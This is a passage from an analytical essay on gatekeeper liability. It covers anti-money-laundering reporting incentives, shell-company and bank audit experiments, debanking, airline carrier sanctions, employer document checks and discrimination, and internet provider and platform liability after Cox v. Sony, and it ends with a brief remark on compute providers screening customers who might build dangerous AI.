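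Other changes narrowed the system. FinCEN postponed reporting duties for investment advisers until 2028. In November 2026 it dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on many more cross-border payments, as reported in Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. In August it permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, confirming an interim rule from March 2025. The exemption makes banks' checks on ownership more important, because investigators can no longer rely on a government list for domestic companies.

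On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to those checks too. Banks would not have to collect ownership details again each time an existing customer opened another account, relief that FinCEN had already granted by order. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. WilmerHale welcomes the first change but warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may scrutinise banks' reasons for asking about immigration.

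### Crying wolf

Banks are fined for failing to file suspicious activity reports, but almost never for filing unnecessary ones. In the model that the economist Előd Takáts built in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), banks facing excessively high fines protect themselves by reporting nearly everything, so investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. It can check each transfer for $10. The check flags 90% of the laundering transfers and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones. If the bank checks every transfer, it flags 1,080 (90 laundering and 990 legitimate) and leaves 8,920 unflagged, of which 10 are laundering. Each report costs $50 to file.

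The police can investigate 600 transfers. If the bank reports only the flagged ones, the police investigate 540 of those and find 45 cases of laundering. They also investigate 60 unreported transfers, chosen at random, because otherwise nobody would find out what the bank had missed. The bank pays a fine when the police find laundering that it didn't report.

For an unflagged transfer, the chance of a fine is 10/8,920 × 60/8,920, or about 1 in 133,000. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting the transfer costs the bank $7.54 on average, which is less than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine is $10 million, the expected cost rises to $75, so the bank reports all 10,000 transfers, and the police can't tell which ones it found suspicious.

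| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Cases the police find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Checks nothing and accepts the fines | 0 | 6 |
| $1 million | Checks and reports the flagged transfers | 1,080 | 45 |
| $10 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 6 |

More generally, the bank reports every transfer once the fine exceeds *c* / (*q* × *r*), where *c* is the cost of a report, *q* is the chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering, and *r* is the chance that the police investigate an unreported transfer. In the example, this threshold is $6.6 million. If the fine is below about $250,000, the bank will skip the checks to save money.

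Takáts's most obvious remedy is to lower the fines. Another is to charge banks for each report, so that they pay something for distracting investigators. A $50 fee would double the cost of a report in the example and raise the upper limit to $13.3 million, so the bank facing a $10 million fine would go back to reporting only flagged transfers. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour that would exempt banks from fines for a period if they have reported well.

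In Takáts's model, the police should investigate more when a crime does more harm, which makes a missed report riskier for the bank. If the police doubled their random checks, the upper limit on the fine would fall to $3.3 million. Fines should therefore fall as the harm rises, which is why Takáts criticises the higher fines in the Patriot Act, passed by Congress after the attacks of September 2001.

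If reports are cheap, there may also be no fine that works. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, the bank would keep checking only if the fine were at least $167,000, but it would report everything if the fine were above $133,000. For a fine to work, automation would have to make the checks cheaper too.

The US evidence in 2006 fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed more and more reports, but federal money-laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports even when they had no suspicion. Still, prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

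A Bank of Italy study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks reported more, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, which predicts that *some* extra pressure will help, and it suggests that these Italian banks had not yet reached the point where more pressure only adds low-quality reports.

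Takáts also assumes that the police learn from a report only that the bank is suspicious. Real reports contain names, amounts and an explanation, and investigators can search them years later. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. The tax authority's criminal investigators opened only 11.7% of their cases because of a Bank Secrecy Act report, but in 88.6% of new cases they could find at least one report on the main suspect. The 88.6% figure includes automatic cash reports, so it overstates how often a bank had been suspicious. Even so, a report that is useless as a lead can help once the police have a name to search for, and extra reports do less harm when investigators search them by name than when someone has to read each one.

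### Posing as customers

Official records mostly cover the cases that went wrong, so it is hard to learn from them whether gatekeepers really check their customers. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to establish who the real owner is. To test such firms for *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman and their team posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails asking 3,773 firms in 182 countries to set up companies.

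Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. One offered to set up an anonymous company "for an extra $25". The researchers varied the emails at random. Mentioning the international rules, or the penalties for breaking them, made firms no more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

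Firms were less likely to answer customers who looked corrupt, such as consultants from high-corruption countries working in government procurement. But the firms that did answer asked them for certified documents less often than they asked ordinary customers. Firms were more cautious about customers with possible links to terrorism, and offered them anonymous companies less often.

Tax havens did better than rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found the same in an analysis of 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The official grades that countries receive for their company ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation in what firms did, and the grades for customer checks explained almost none. But in *Global Shell Games*, several countries that license and regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Many countries, including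 the US, did not regulate them at the time, so the failures there are little evidence of how gatekeepers behave when someone inspects them.

Banks are a better test, since regulators inspect them and sometimes fine them billions. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real companies and sent some 5,000 banks about 15,000 emails asking for a corporate account. Some of the companies appeared to pose a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others appeared innocuous. Banks treated the two groups almost alike in how often they replied, how often they offered an account and how well they identified the owner.

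*Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an earlier draft, also reported that banks treated a company with $500,000 in business much like one with $30 million. A bank that weighed profit against the risk of a fine should have responded to both. The researchers think banks follow organisational scripts instead, with front-line staff giving standard answers to standard requests. The 116 scholars they surveyed beforehand had expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

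The experiment's approach to the banks had a weakness. About three-quarters of them had ignored a harmless test email, so many may treat any unsolicited message from a foreign company as junk. A first reply also comes well before the compliance department reviews the customer, so a bank could fail this test and still catch the customer later. But the result casts doubt on whether a duty to "consider the risk" will change what front-line staff do. A short list of documents to collect from every customer is cruder, but it's easier to put in a script and for an inspector to check.

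Official rules have tightened since the first experiment. The team repeated it in 2020–21, and Findley (2022) reports initial signs that firms' behaviour has changed in line with the law in some important respects.

Inspectors can also fail to notice that a bank's compliance programme exists only on paper, even when the bank's own staff know. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) assesses one remedy, paying employees who report serious failures. FinCEN has had a whistleblower programme since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal 2025, though it hasn't yet finished the rules for paying rewards.

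### How much criminal money the system stops

The rules against money laundering are the most elaborate gatekeeping system in the world, but they may do little to stop the crime they target. In the best-known estimate, Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, concluded in 2020 that the rules take less than 0.1% of criminals' money and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

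Both the intercepted share and the cost are uncertain. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Takáts cites an FBI estimate from 2001 of $600 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the intercepted share by a factor of 2.5, which would still leave it well below 1%. The cost is also hard to estimate because banks would check many of their customers anyway to avoid fraud and bad loans. Judge and Kashyap (2024) consider the US system expensive but pivotal to law enforcement, and they find the public and academic debate about it extremely limited.

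Critics of such estimates mainly object that interception is the wrong measure, since a bank can prevent laundering by turning away a drug dealer without seizing any money. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the money they handle. A 10% fee on $1 trillion would cost criminals $100 billion, a hundred times what they would lose if governments intercepted 0.1%. The rules don't account for all of that cost, since criminals would have to hide their money from the police anyway. But researchers could track the price of laundering over time, and a rise would suggest that the rules were making laundering harder.

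The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes work co-authored by the economist Alessandro Peri on how rules against money laundering in one part of the world can push it into other areas and methods. A country's rules can then look successful because launderers have moved to another country.

Governments are much better at intercepting stolen money when someone reports a particular theft. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, and its partners froze half of it. These reports are more effective because the victim has already identified the crime and knows where the money went. Most of a bank's work under anti-money-laundering rules is looking for crimes that nobody has reported.

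### Closing accounts

A bank that can't tell whether a customer is risky can close the account instead of investigating. If an account earns the bank $100 a year and a proper review costs $400, closing it is cheaper, even if the customer is almost certainly honest. The same reasoning applies to whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer shops, charities working in war zones or people from a particular country. This is what banks call de-risking and customers call debanking. With auditors, the danger was that higher fees would cause honest clients to leave, whereas here the bank itself ends the relationship.

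UK banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017, when new money-laundering regulations came in, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Debanked* (2024). The institute is a free-market think tank and critical of the rules. In about half of the 2021/22 closures, the bank couldn't satisfy itself that the customer was not involved in laundering or terrorist financing, and these cases alone were nearly four times the total for 2017. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but the figures can't show how many, because a bank that closes an account for lack of information never learns whether the customer was one.

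Governments can also use banks' caution to put pressure on lawful businesses. Between 2013 and 2017 the US Department of Justice ran Operation Choke Point, named after the idea that all criminals eventually have to use a bank. Anthony (2025), in testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the authorities also aimed it at payday lenders, whose loans were legal but politically controversial. FinCEN's latest proposal, from a very different administration, would also use money-laundering checks to serve another policy, through its questions about immigration status. Any gatekeeper that most people can't do without gives a government an easy way to discourage activities it hasn't banned.

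### Reporting by lawyers, accountants and underwriters

In their 2016 article *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels propose that lawyers, accountants and investment banks report suspicions in return for immunity. The plan is modelled on banks' reporting duty, and these professions would only have to report a suspicious deal, not stop it.

Tuch sees two advantages to the reporting duty besides making warning signs harder to ignore. It applies early in a deal, before the adviser has become too close to the client to object, and it lets a single regulator combine reports from people who each understand only part of the transaction.

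His reservation is that a broad immunity would weaken care and a narrow one would only add cost. Another objection to broad immunity follows from Takáts's model. Suppose an underwriter could owe investors $20 million and a report costs it $1,000 to prepare. If filing the report removes the liability, it is worth filing whenever the chance of having to pay is above 1 in 20,000, which would be true of many honest deals. Takáts's own safe harbour is less prone to needless filing because a bank earns it by reporting well, so filing many worthless reports would not qualify.

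Takáts also feared that auditors would mark so much information as important after Congress increased their liability in 2002 that investors couldn't find what mattered. The average annual report of a large US company had already grown from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

Tuch's proposal that gatekeepers share information also has a parallel in banking. US law lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 have registered, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange. If lawyers and underwriters were allowed but not required to share information, they might not do it much more often.

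## Airlines and employers: checking documents under threat of fines

Airlines and employers have a simpler job than banks, which must decide for themselves which customers look suspicious. Immigration law lists the documents that airlines and employers must check, and they are fined for carrying or hiring someone who lacks them. Airlines are harder to evade than employers. A traveller refused by one airline will usually be refused by the next, since all airlines face the same fines, while an unauthorised worker needs only one willing employer among millions.

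### What an airline pays

Carrier sanctions are penalties on transport companies that bring in passengers without valid papers. The US has had them since the early twentieth century, when they applied to steamships. Under Title 8, §1323 of the US Code, an airline may not bring in a foreigner from overseas without a valid passport and any required visa. The fine per passenger was $3,000 in 1990 and is now $7,093, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2025). US agencies normally raise their fines every January. They could not in 2026 because a government shutdown had left them without price data for October 2025, so Vought (2026) told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the old amounts.

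The airline must also take the passenger back, at its own expense if there is no return ticket, and sometimes pay for detention. Its aircraft can't get clearance to leave while a fine is undecided or unpaid, unless the airline puts down a deposit or a bond. The airline can avoid the fine by showing that it didn't know, and could not reasonably have known, that the traveller needed a passport or visa. Liability is close to strict, but the government can reduce or waive the fine for an airline that followed the rules on screening passengers.

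EU countries can choose among three kinds of fine for carriers, according to a summary of a 2001 directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They can set a maximum fine of €5,000 or more per passenger, a minimum fine of €3,000 or more per passenger, or a lump sum for each infringement, with a maximum of €500,000 or more regardless of the number of passengers. Unlike the second option, the first lets officials impose a small fine in a particular case. Countries may also seize the vehicle or withdraw the carrier's licence.

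It is hard to say how much illegal travel these fines prevent. Sixteen years after the directive, Baird (2017) was the first to compare enforcement statistics across European countries, and described the evidence on how governments apply the sanctions as limited. Like the record on auditors, enforcement statistics also mostly cover failures.

### Inspectors who need favours from airlines

An airline that has brought in a passenger who is refused entry still has to help remove them. The sociologist Janet Gilboy spent 102 days at a large US airport around 1990, watching and interviewing the immigration inspectors who questioned doubtful arrivals. Gilboy reports in *Implications of "Third-Party" Involvement in Enforcement* (1997) that about 1,600 foreigners went through inspection each day. Inspectors took 35 to 40 of them aside for further questions and sent one or two back.

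The inspectors badly wanted these people to leave the same day. Detention cost money, and a traveller who stayed overnight might ask for a hearing or have a relative call a politician. The law required the airline to return them on its next available flight, but airlines sometimes stalled when that flight was full, because the returning passenger would take a paying customer's seat. If the airline had no more flights that day, the inspectors needed it to give the return ticket to a competitor, which the law did not require.

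Inspectors therefore fitted their interviews to the departure times. In one case they put a man on a plane with another traveller's ticket, with the airline staff's knowledge. Gilboy concludes that inspectors and airlines came to expect favours from each other, within limits. An agency owes a company nothing for help the law requires, but if it depends on voluntary help it has to keep the company friendly, which gives it a reason to go easy on a company it is supposed to police. Gilboy mentions a similar relationship between British banks and investigators, who wanted the banks to freeze assets and explain records though the law didn't require it.

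*The privatisation of immigration control through carrier sanctions* (Scholten, 2015) covers states, carriers and passengers in the Dutch and British systems. In *On responsibilisation and remote border control instruments*, a review of the thesis behind the book, Staring notes that Scholten calls the three a triangle. The passenger has the weakest position of the three. European carriers have a right to defend themselves and to appeal against a fine, but a traveller turned away at check-in is not a party to those proceedings.

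### Refugees without papers

Refugees may be unable to get a passport from the government persecuting them, or a visa from the country they hope to reach, so some travel on forged documents. Wegera's *How are Migrants, Especially Male Asylum Seekers, Deterred from Safe Journeys* (2021) argues that closer document checks have pushed people onto dangerous routes to the UK.

The EU directive exempts carriers from its fines when the passenger is seeking international protection. The exemption is of limited help because the airline has to decide whether to board the passenger before he has made a claim to any official. Suppose a check-in clerk is 90% sure that a man without a visa will ask for asylum when he lands. If the fine is, say, €3,000, the remaining 10% chance costs the airline €300 on average, which could easily exceed its profit on the seat. The clerk also has no way to test the man's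 story, and the airline won't be fined for refusing to board him.

*Examining hidden coercion at state borders* (2014) argues that carrier sanctions are a form of state coercion, hidden because private companies apply it far from the border, and that they would be unjustified even if states may use coercion at the border. Border officials see the people they refuse and can hear asylum claims, but when an airline refuses someone abroad, the destination country may never learn that the person wanted to come. This difference weakens one possible defence of the sanctions, that a state which may refuse entry may also stop people from setting out.

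Travel documents are also an imperfect guide to who should be allowed in. DOJ OIG's *INS and Airline Industry Relations* (2000), a report by the Justice Department's inspectors, points out that immigration officers have to stop everyone the law excludes, while airlines only have to stop passengers with improper documents, a smaller group. Airlines therefore have no reason to ask about anything else. A tourist who has a genuine visa but plans to work illegally can board, while a refugee with a forged passport can't if the clerk notices the forgery.

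### The form every employer fills in

The US Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 gave employers a similar job. They must not knowingly hire anyone who lacks permission to work, and they must examine each new employee's documents and complete Form I-9. The fine for knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker is $716 to $5,724 for a first offence and up to $28,619 for a third or later one. An employer who gets the paperwork wrong can be fined $288 to $2,861 even if the worker is a US citizen.

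GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the law's first years in *Immigration Reform* (1990). By September 1989, immigration officials had moved to fine employers for about 3,500 violations of the ban on knowingly employing unauthorized workers and about 36,000 failures to complete the form. An inspector can find a missing form by checking the files, but the other violation requires proof of what the employer knew.

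Workers could prove their status with any of 17 documents, including a Social Security card, and many of the workers officials caught had forged or fraudulently obtained documents. The government generally could not penalise an employer who had accepted a forgery that looked genuine. This protection keeps a restaurant owner from being liable for missing a forgery that might fool an expert, but it also lets an employer who wants cheap labour accept a good forgery and file the form. An honest employer gains little by looking more closely, and may break anti-discrimination law by asking only some workers for better proof.

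The federal government later introduced an electronic check, now called E-Verify, which compares the details on the form with official records. It catches a worker who has made up a Social Security number, but one who borrows a real person's name and number can still pass because those details match the records. Under this system, errors in the records can also make a lawful worker look unauthorised.

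GAO still thought the 1986 law had apparently reduced illegal immigration, though it called the evidence inconclusive. It relied on a statistical study by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, and on two surveys in Mexico in which people said that work in the US had become harder to find. If the law did work, one reason may be that a forged card takes money and effort to get, so even a weak check can deter some people.

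### What GAO found about discrimination

Congress had worried that employers would try to avoid fines by turning away anyone who looked or sounded foreign. It therefore banned discrimination by employers with four or more workers and told GAO to find out whether the fines had caused a widespread pattern of discrimination. If they had, Congress could consider repealing the fines.

GAO mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 9,491 employers, chosen to cover different regions and industries. It then removed those that had closed, could not be found or did no hiring. Of the 6,317 that remained, 4,362 sent back usable answers. GAO promised the employers anonymity. It listed practices and asked which ones they had begun because of the 1986 law, without ever using the word "discrimination".

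GAO estimated that 461,000 employers, or 10% of the 4.6 million the survey represented, had begun to discriminate by national origin because of the law. About 5% of all employers had stopped hiring people whose appearance or accent made the employer suspicious, or people who presented Puerto Rican birth certificates, although Puerto Ricans are US citizens. About 8% checked the papers only of people who seemed foreign. Another 430,000 employers had begun to discriminate only by citizenship status, for example by hiring nobody born outside the US or refusing valid temporary work permits. Altogether, 19% had begun at least one illegal practice.

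These figures depend on employers' own accounts. Some employers may have exaggerated in the hope of getting the fines repealed, and others may have hidden what they did. GAO had no good measure of discrimination from before 1986 and no group of employers not covered by the law to use for comparison. There was no change after the law in the rate at which state employment offices placed minority applicants in jobs or in the number of complaints to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, but GAO considered both measures too insensitive to be conclusive. The finding on selective checks is the hardest to attribute to anything other than the law, because no employer could have applied the new checks selectively before they existed.

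GAO also sent pairs of young men to apply for 360 jobs advertised in Chicago and San Diego newspapers. One man in each pair was Hispanic with a foreign accent, and the other was what GAO called Anglo, without one. The researchers matched the two men's education and work experience and gave both the same kinds of identity documents. The Anglo applicants received 129 job offers and the Hispanic applicants 85. Employers treated the Hispanic applicant worse in about 31% of cases and the Anglo applicant worse in 11%.

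This experiment is better evidence of discrimination than the survey, since GAO observed what employers did, but it is weaker evidence that the law was the cause, because employers could have treated Hispanic applicants just as badly in 1985, before the law passed. GAO combined the results of both studies and concluded that the law had caused a substantial amount of the discrimination, which it described as serious but not pervasive. It blamed poor understanding of the law, the confusing range of documents and the fear of forgeries. It suggested reducing the number of accepted documents, making them harder to forge and applying the same check to everyone.

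### Why gatekeepers turn away honest people

A gatekeeper compares what it loses by refusing someone with what it risks by letting them through. Suppose an airline makes $200 profit on a ticket and would pay $600 to fly a passenger back. With the fine of $7,093, carrying someone with bad papers costs it $7,693. If *p* is the chance that a passenger's papers are bad, refusing is cheaper whenever *p* × $7,693 is more than $200, or when *p* is above 2.6%. Among passengers right at that threshold, the airline would turn away about 37 people with good papers for every one with bad papers.

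A higher fine makes the airline refuse more honest passengers unless it gets better at telling them apart from those with bad papers. If the fine doubled, the airline would refuse anyone with more than about a 1.4% chance of having bad papers. Better documents help because they let the clerk clear most honest passengers quickly, leaving only a few doubtful ones.

An employer with two equally good applicants loses almost nothing by refusing one. Even a slight, mistaken fear of a fine is then enough to decide who gets the job, and an employer who misunderstands the good-faith defence may well have that fear. The same employer would probably take the risk for a skilled welder after months of searching. Over-blocking therefore most affects people whom the gatekeeper can easily replace. Banks that drop whole groups of small customers are making a similar calculation, and a compute provider with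 a waiting list for its chips would lose very little by refusing a start-up with unfamiliar owners.

The law can discourage wrongful refusals by making them expensive. If the airline in the example owed $600 to each honest passenger it refused, it would refuse people only when *p* was above about 9.6%. At that level it would turn away nine honest passengers for each one with bad papers, instead of 37.

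The 1986 law's ban on discrimination should have had this effect on employers, but they had much less reason to fear it than the fines for hiring unauthorised workers. By the end of October 1989, the office that enforced the ban had received 708 complaints and reached 83 settlements, which included penalties against four employers. GAO pointed out that many victims never realise they have been treated unfairly. In its hiring experiment, a Hispanic applicant asked about a job at a lunch counter and was told that the position was filled. About two hours later, the manager interviewed the Anglo applicant for three minutes and offered him the job.

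## Internet access providers and platforms: liability for what users do

Unlike airlines and employers, which have statutes specifying which documents they must check, US internet companies have mostly had to work out their duties from lawsuits. In these suits, a court decides afterwards whether a company shares the blame for what a user did. The biggest, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, ended with a Supreme Court decision on 25 March 2026. Record companies wanted Cox, which sells internet access to millions of subscribers, to pay for music that some subscribers had copied illegally.

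### The notices and the verdict

In 2013 and 2014, an agent for the record companies monitored file-sharing networks and reported to Cox the internet address of each connection that seemed to be offering pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports at least 163,148 notices over two years.

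Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests to stop and ended with account termination. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeated infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement at that time meant knowingly making a material contribution to someone else's infringement. Vicarious liability in copyright law covers anyone, not just employers, who profits directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to supervise. The jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. Copyright law lets a jury award from $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful, so the total could have been anywhere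 from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

In 2024 an appeals court rejected the vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox earned nothing extra from piracy. It upheld the contributory infringement claim, reasoning that Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them because it didn't want to lose the revenue. The court also ordered a new trial on damages, which never took place. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on vicarious liability, and all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement.

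### Inducement and tailored services

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices, who held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its customers to use the service to infringe. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough, and neither is failing to cut them off. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

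A service counts as tailored to infringement only if it has no other substantial use. This test comes from a 1984 case in which two film studios sued Sony for selling video recorders, which people used to copy television programmes. The Court held that Sony wasn't liable because the recorders had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later, which some broadcasters were happy to allow. Internet access also has many substantial lawful uses, so it doesn't meet the test.

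The inducement rule comes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which involved two companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had forced to close. They also did not try to filter out pirated files, and their advertising revenue grew with use of the software. The Court found that these facts together showed an unlawful purpose, though it said the lack of filtering alone would not have been enough. Cox had never promoted piracy, and its warnings, though weak, discouraged it.

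Ochoa objects that neither of the earlier cases made these the only two grounds for liability, and that the appeals courts had used the broader test of knowledge and material contribution for over 50 years. He also thinks the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with a customer after selling a video recorder, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with each household and could end it. Cox could therefore act as a chaperone, in Kraakman's sense, as well as a bouncer, but the majority's rule gives it no more responsibility than a shop.

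Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept a third route to liability, the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that a wrong is substantially certain to follow. Sotomayor still thought Cox should win, because a notice identified only a connection, not the person using it. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone using the connection was likely to infringe again, but not which family member it was, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served hospitals, military bases, student housing and smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own.

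The ruling quickly affected other cases. In April the Supreme Court told an appeals court to reconsider a similar judgment against another provider, Grande. The record companies dropped other similar suits, and the provider RCN has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the last one (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*).

### Why providers would still use the safe harbour

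Congress tried to settle the question of online piracy in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which gives internet companies a safe harbour from copyright claims. To qualify, all of them must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Companies that host users' files must also take down infringing material promptly when a copyright owner notifies them, but they don't have to look for it themselves. Cox had lost this protection in an earlier case because it didn't seriously apply its policy on repeat infringers.

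A company has reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions only if it would face a real risk of liability without it. A provider will spend $5 million a year on compliance to avoid an expected $50 million in damages, but not to avoid an expected $1 million. Sotomayor objected that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete for internet access providers, because they no longer face any realistic prospect of secondary liability, whatever they know and whatever they do about it. Thomas replied that the safe harbour only creates a defence and doesn't make anyone liable. His reading of the statute is sound, but it doesn't answer the point about incentives.

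Providers may still keep their copyright policies. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case* advises them to keep robust ones, since abandoning them could support other legal theories and provoke Congress. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, denies that the Court told providers to ignore infringement. Companies that host files have a stronger reason to comply, because they might be held directly or vicariously liable for infringement, and neither claim requires proof of intent. Congress could also change the statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) points out, for example by defining how much knowledge makes a provider liable or by making some of the safe harbour's steps compulsory.

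### Aiding and abetting terrorism

Copyright law doesn't mention secondary liability, so the justices could treat that as a reason for caution. But the federal statute at issue in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) does provide for it, letting victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under that statute. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended its videos, and that they had removed too few of its accounts.

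The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires a person to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, and the companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else, including algorithms that matched all kinds of videos with the people likely to watch them. The relatives couldn't connect the platforms to this particular attack, and the Court found no general duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for illegal ends. Otherwise a phone company could be liable for drug deals its customers arranged by phone.

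The Court took its test from a 1983 case about a woman who kept the books for her partner, a professional burglar. She had to pay damages for a murder he committed during a burglary, though she wasn't there. Her help was indirect, but she had given it for years and in ways that made sense only if she knew about the burglaries. A platform with hundreds of millions of users, by contrast, does very little for any one of them and knows very little about what they are planning.

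### The argument for liability

Both rulings depended on how much the company was to blame, which some scholars think is the wrong test. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner argued that access providers should bear some responsibility for the viruses and other malicious code that pass through their networks. The person who writes a virus is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage, while the provider controls the connection through which the code spreads and can help trace its source. Lichtman and Posner considered immunity hard to defend and inconsistent with ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but left open whether liability should be strict or based on negligence.

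Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley went further in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability* (2005). They criticized courts for focusing on how involved an intermediary was in the misconduct, and argued that courts should ask who could best control it, even if that party had done nothing wrong. The best gatekeeper would depend on the kind of misconduct. An offshore gambling site can ignore an American court but can't easily operate without card payments, so payment companies may be the right gatekeepers for gambling even if access providers are the right ones for something else. This again applies the least-cost-avoider principle, with the same qualification that an intermediary's leverage may be limited, since a pirate disconnected by one access provider may sign up with another.

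### The argument against it

The main objection to liability is over-blocking. Suppose a household pays its internet provider $600 a year. If the provider might owe $100,000 for every song copied on that connection, it loses money on any household with more than a 0.6% chance of triggering one such award. After a notice or two, the provider's safe choice would be to cut off the whole family. Ochoa considers losing internet access a disproportionate penalty for an alleged infringement. He supports the result in *Cox* partly for that reason, though he prefers Sotomayor's reasoning. A provider that wrongly cuts off a household bears very little of the harm, as does an employer that wrongly rejects an applicant who looks or sounds foreign.

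Over-blocking users' posts also suppresses lawful speech. Suppose someone posts evidence that a mayor takes bribes, and the mayor threatens to sue the platform for defamation. The post may be worth a great deal to the town, but it earns the platform only a few cents in advertising. If the platform is liable for false posts and can't tell whether this one is true, it will delete the post. In a formal model by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang, platforms may likewise remove too much because they don't capture the full benefit of what they host.

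Two early cases show how a badly designed rule can also discourage platforms from checking what their users post. In 1991 a court compared the online service CompuServe to a library and held that it wasn't liable for a defamatory post it had no reason to know about. Four years later another court held that a competitor, Prodigy, was responsible for its users' posts because it moderated its message boards, as a newspaper edits what it prints. A company could therefore avoid liability by not moderating. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an internet service as the publisher of what its users post and so let platforms moderate as much or as little as they liked.

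Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so copyright gives some idea of what platforms do when they can be held liable. Spier and Van Loo (2025) report in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that YouTube processed more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automatically, and that most led to the removal of content. They also note that many commentators think the system removes too much lawful material. The threat of liability clearly made YouTube act, but we can't tell from the number of removals how many were mistakes.

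### When platforms have their own reasons to act

Spier and Van Loo think courts and Congress relied on shallow economics when they exempted platforms from liability. Bad actors bring in money because they see advertisements, pay fees, and sometimes post lurid material that keeps other people on the site. But users also leave platforms that feel dangerous, so a platform has to weigh the revenue from bad actors against the loss of other users, and the result depends largely on who gets hurt.

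If the victims are users who understand the risk, the platform has a good reason to protect them. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell similarly argued that manufacturers of ordinary products will make them safer even without the threat of lawsuits, because buyers pay more for safer goods. Amazon's lawyers have cited this argument in court. Spier and Van Loo accept it for familiar products and well-informed buyers, but they doubt that it applies to platforms, whose users rarely know how the company handles user data or dangerous sellers.

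Market pressure on platforms to prevent harm is weakest when the victims are bystanders rather than users. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video may have no account on the site that hosts it, so she can't punish the site by leaving. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest here, and are astonished that Section 230 doesn't distinguish between harm to users and harm to bystanders. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt are also bystanders. A compute provider has every reason to stop a customer who attacks its other customers or doesn't pay its bills, but much less reason to stop one who endangers only bystanders.

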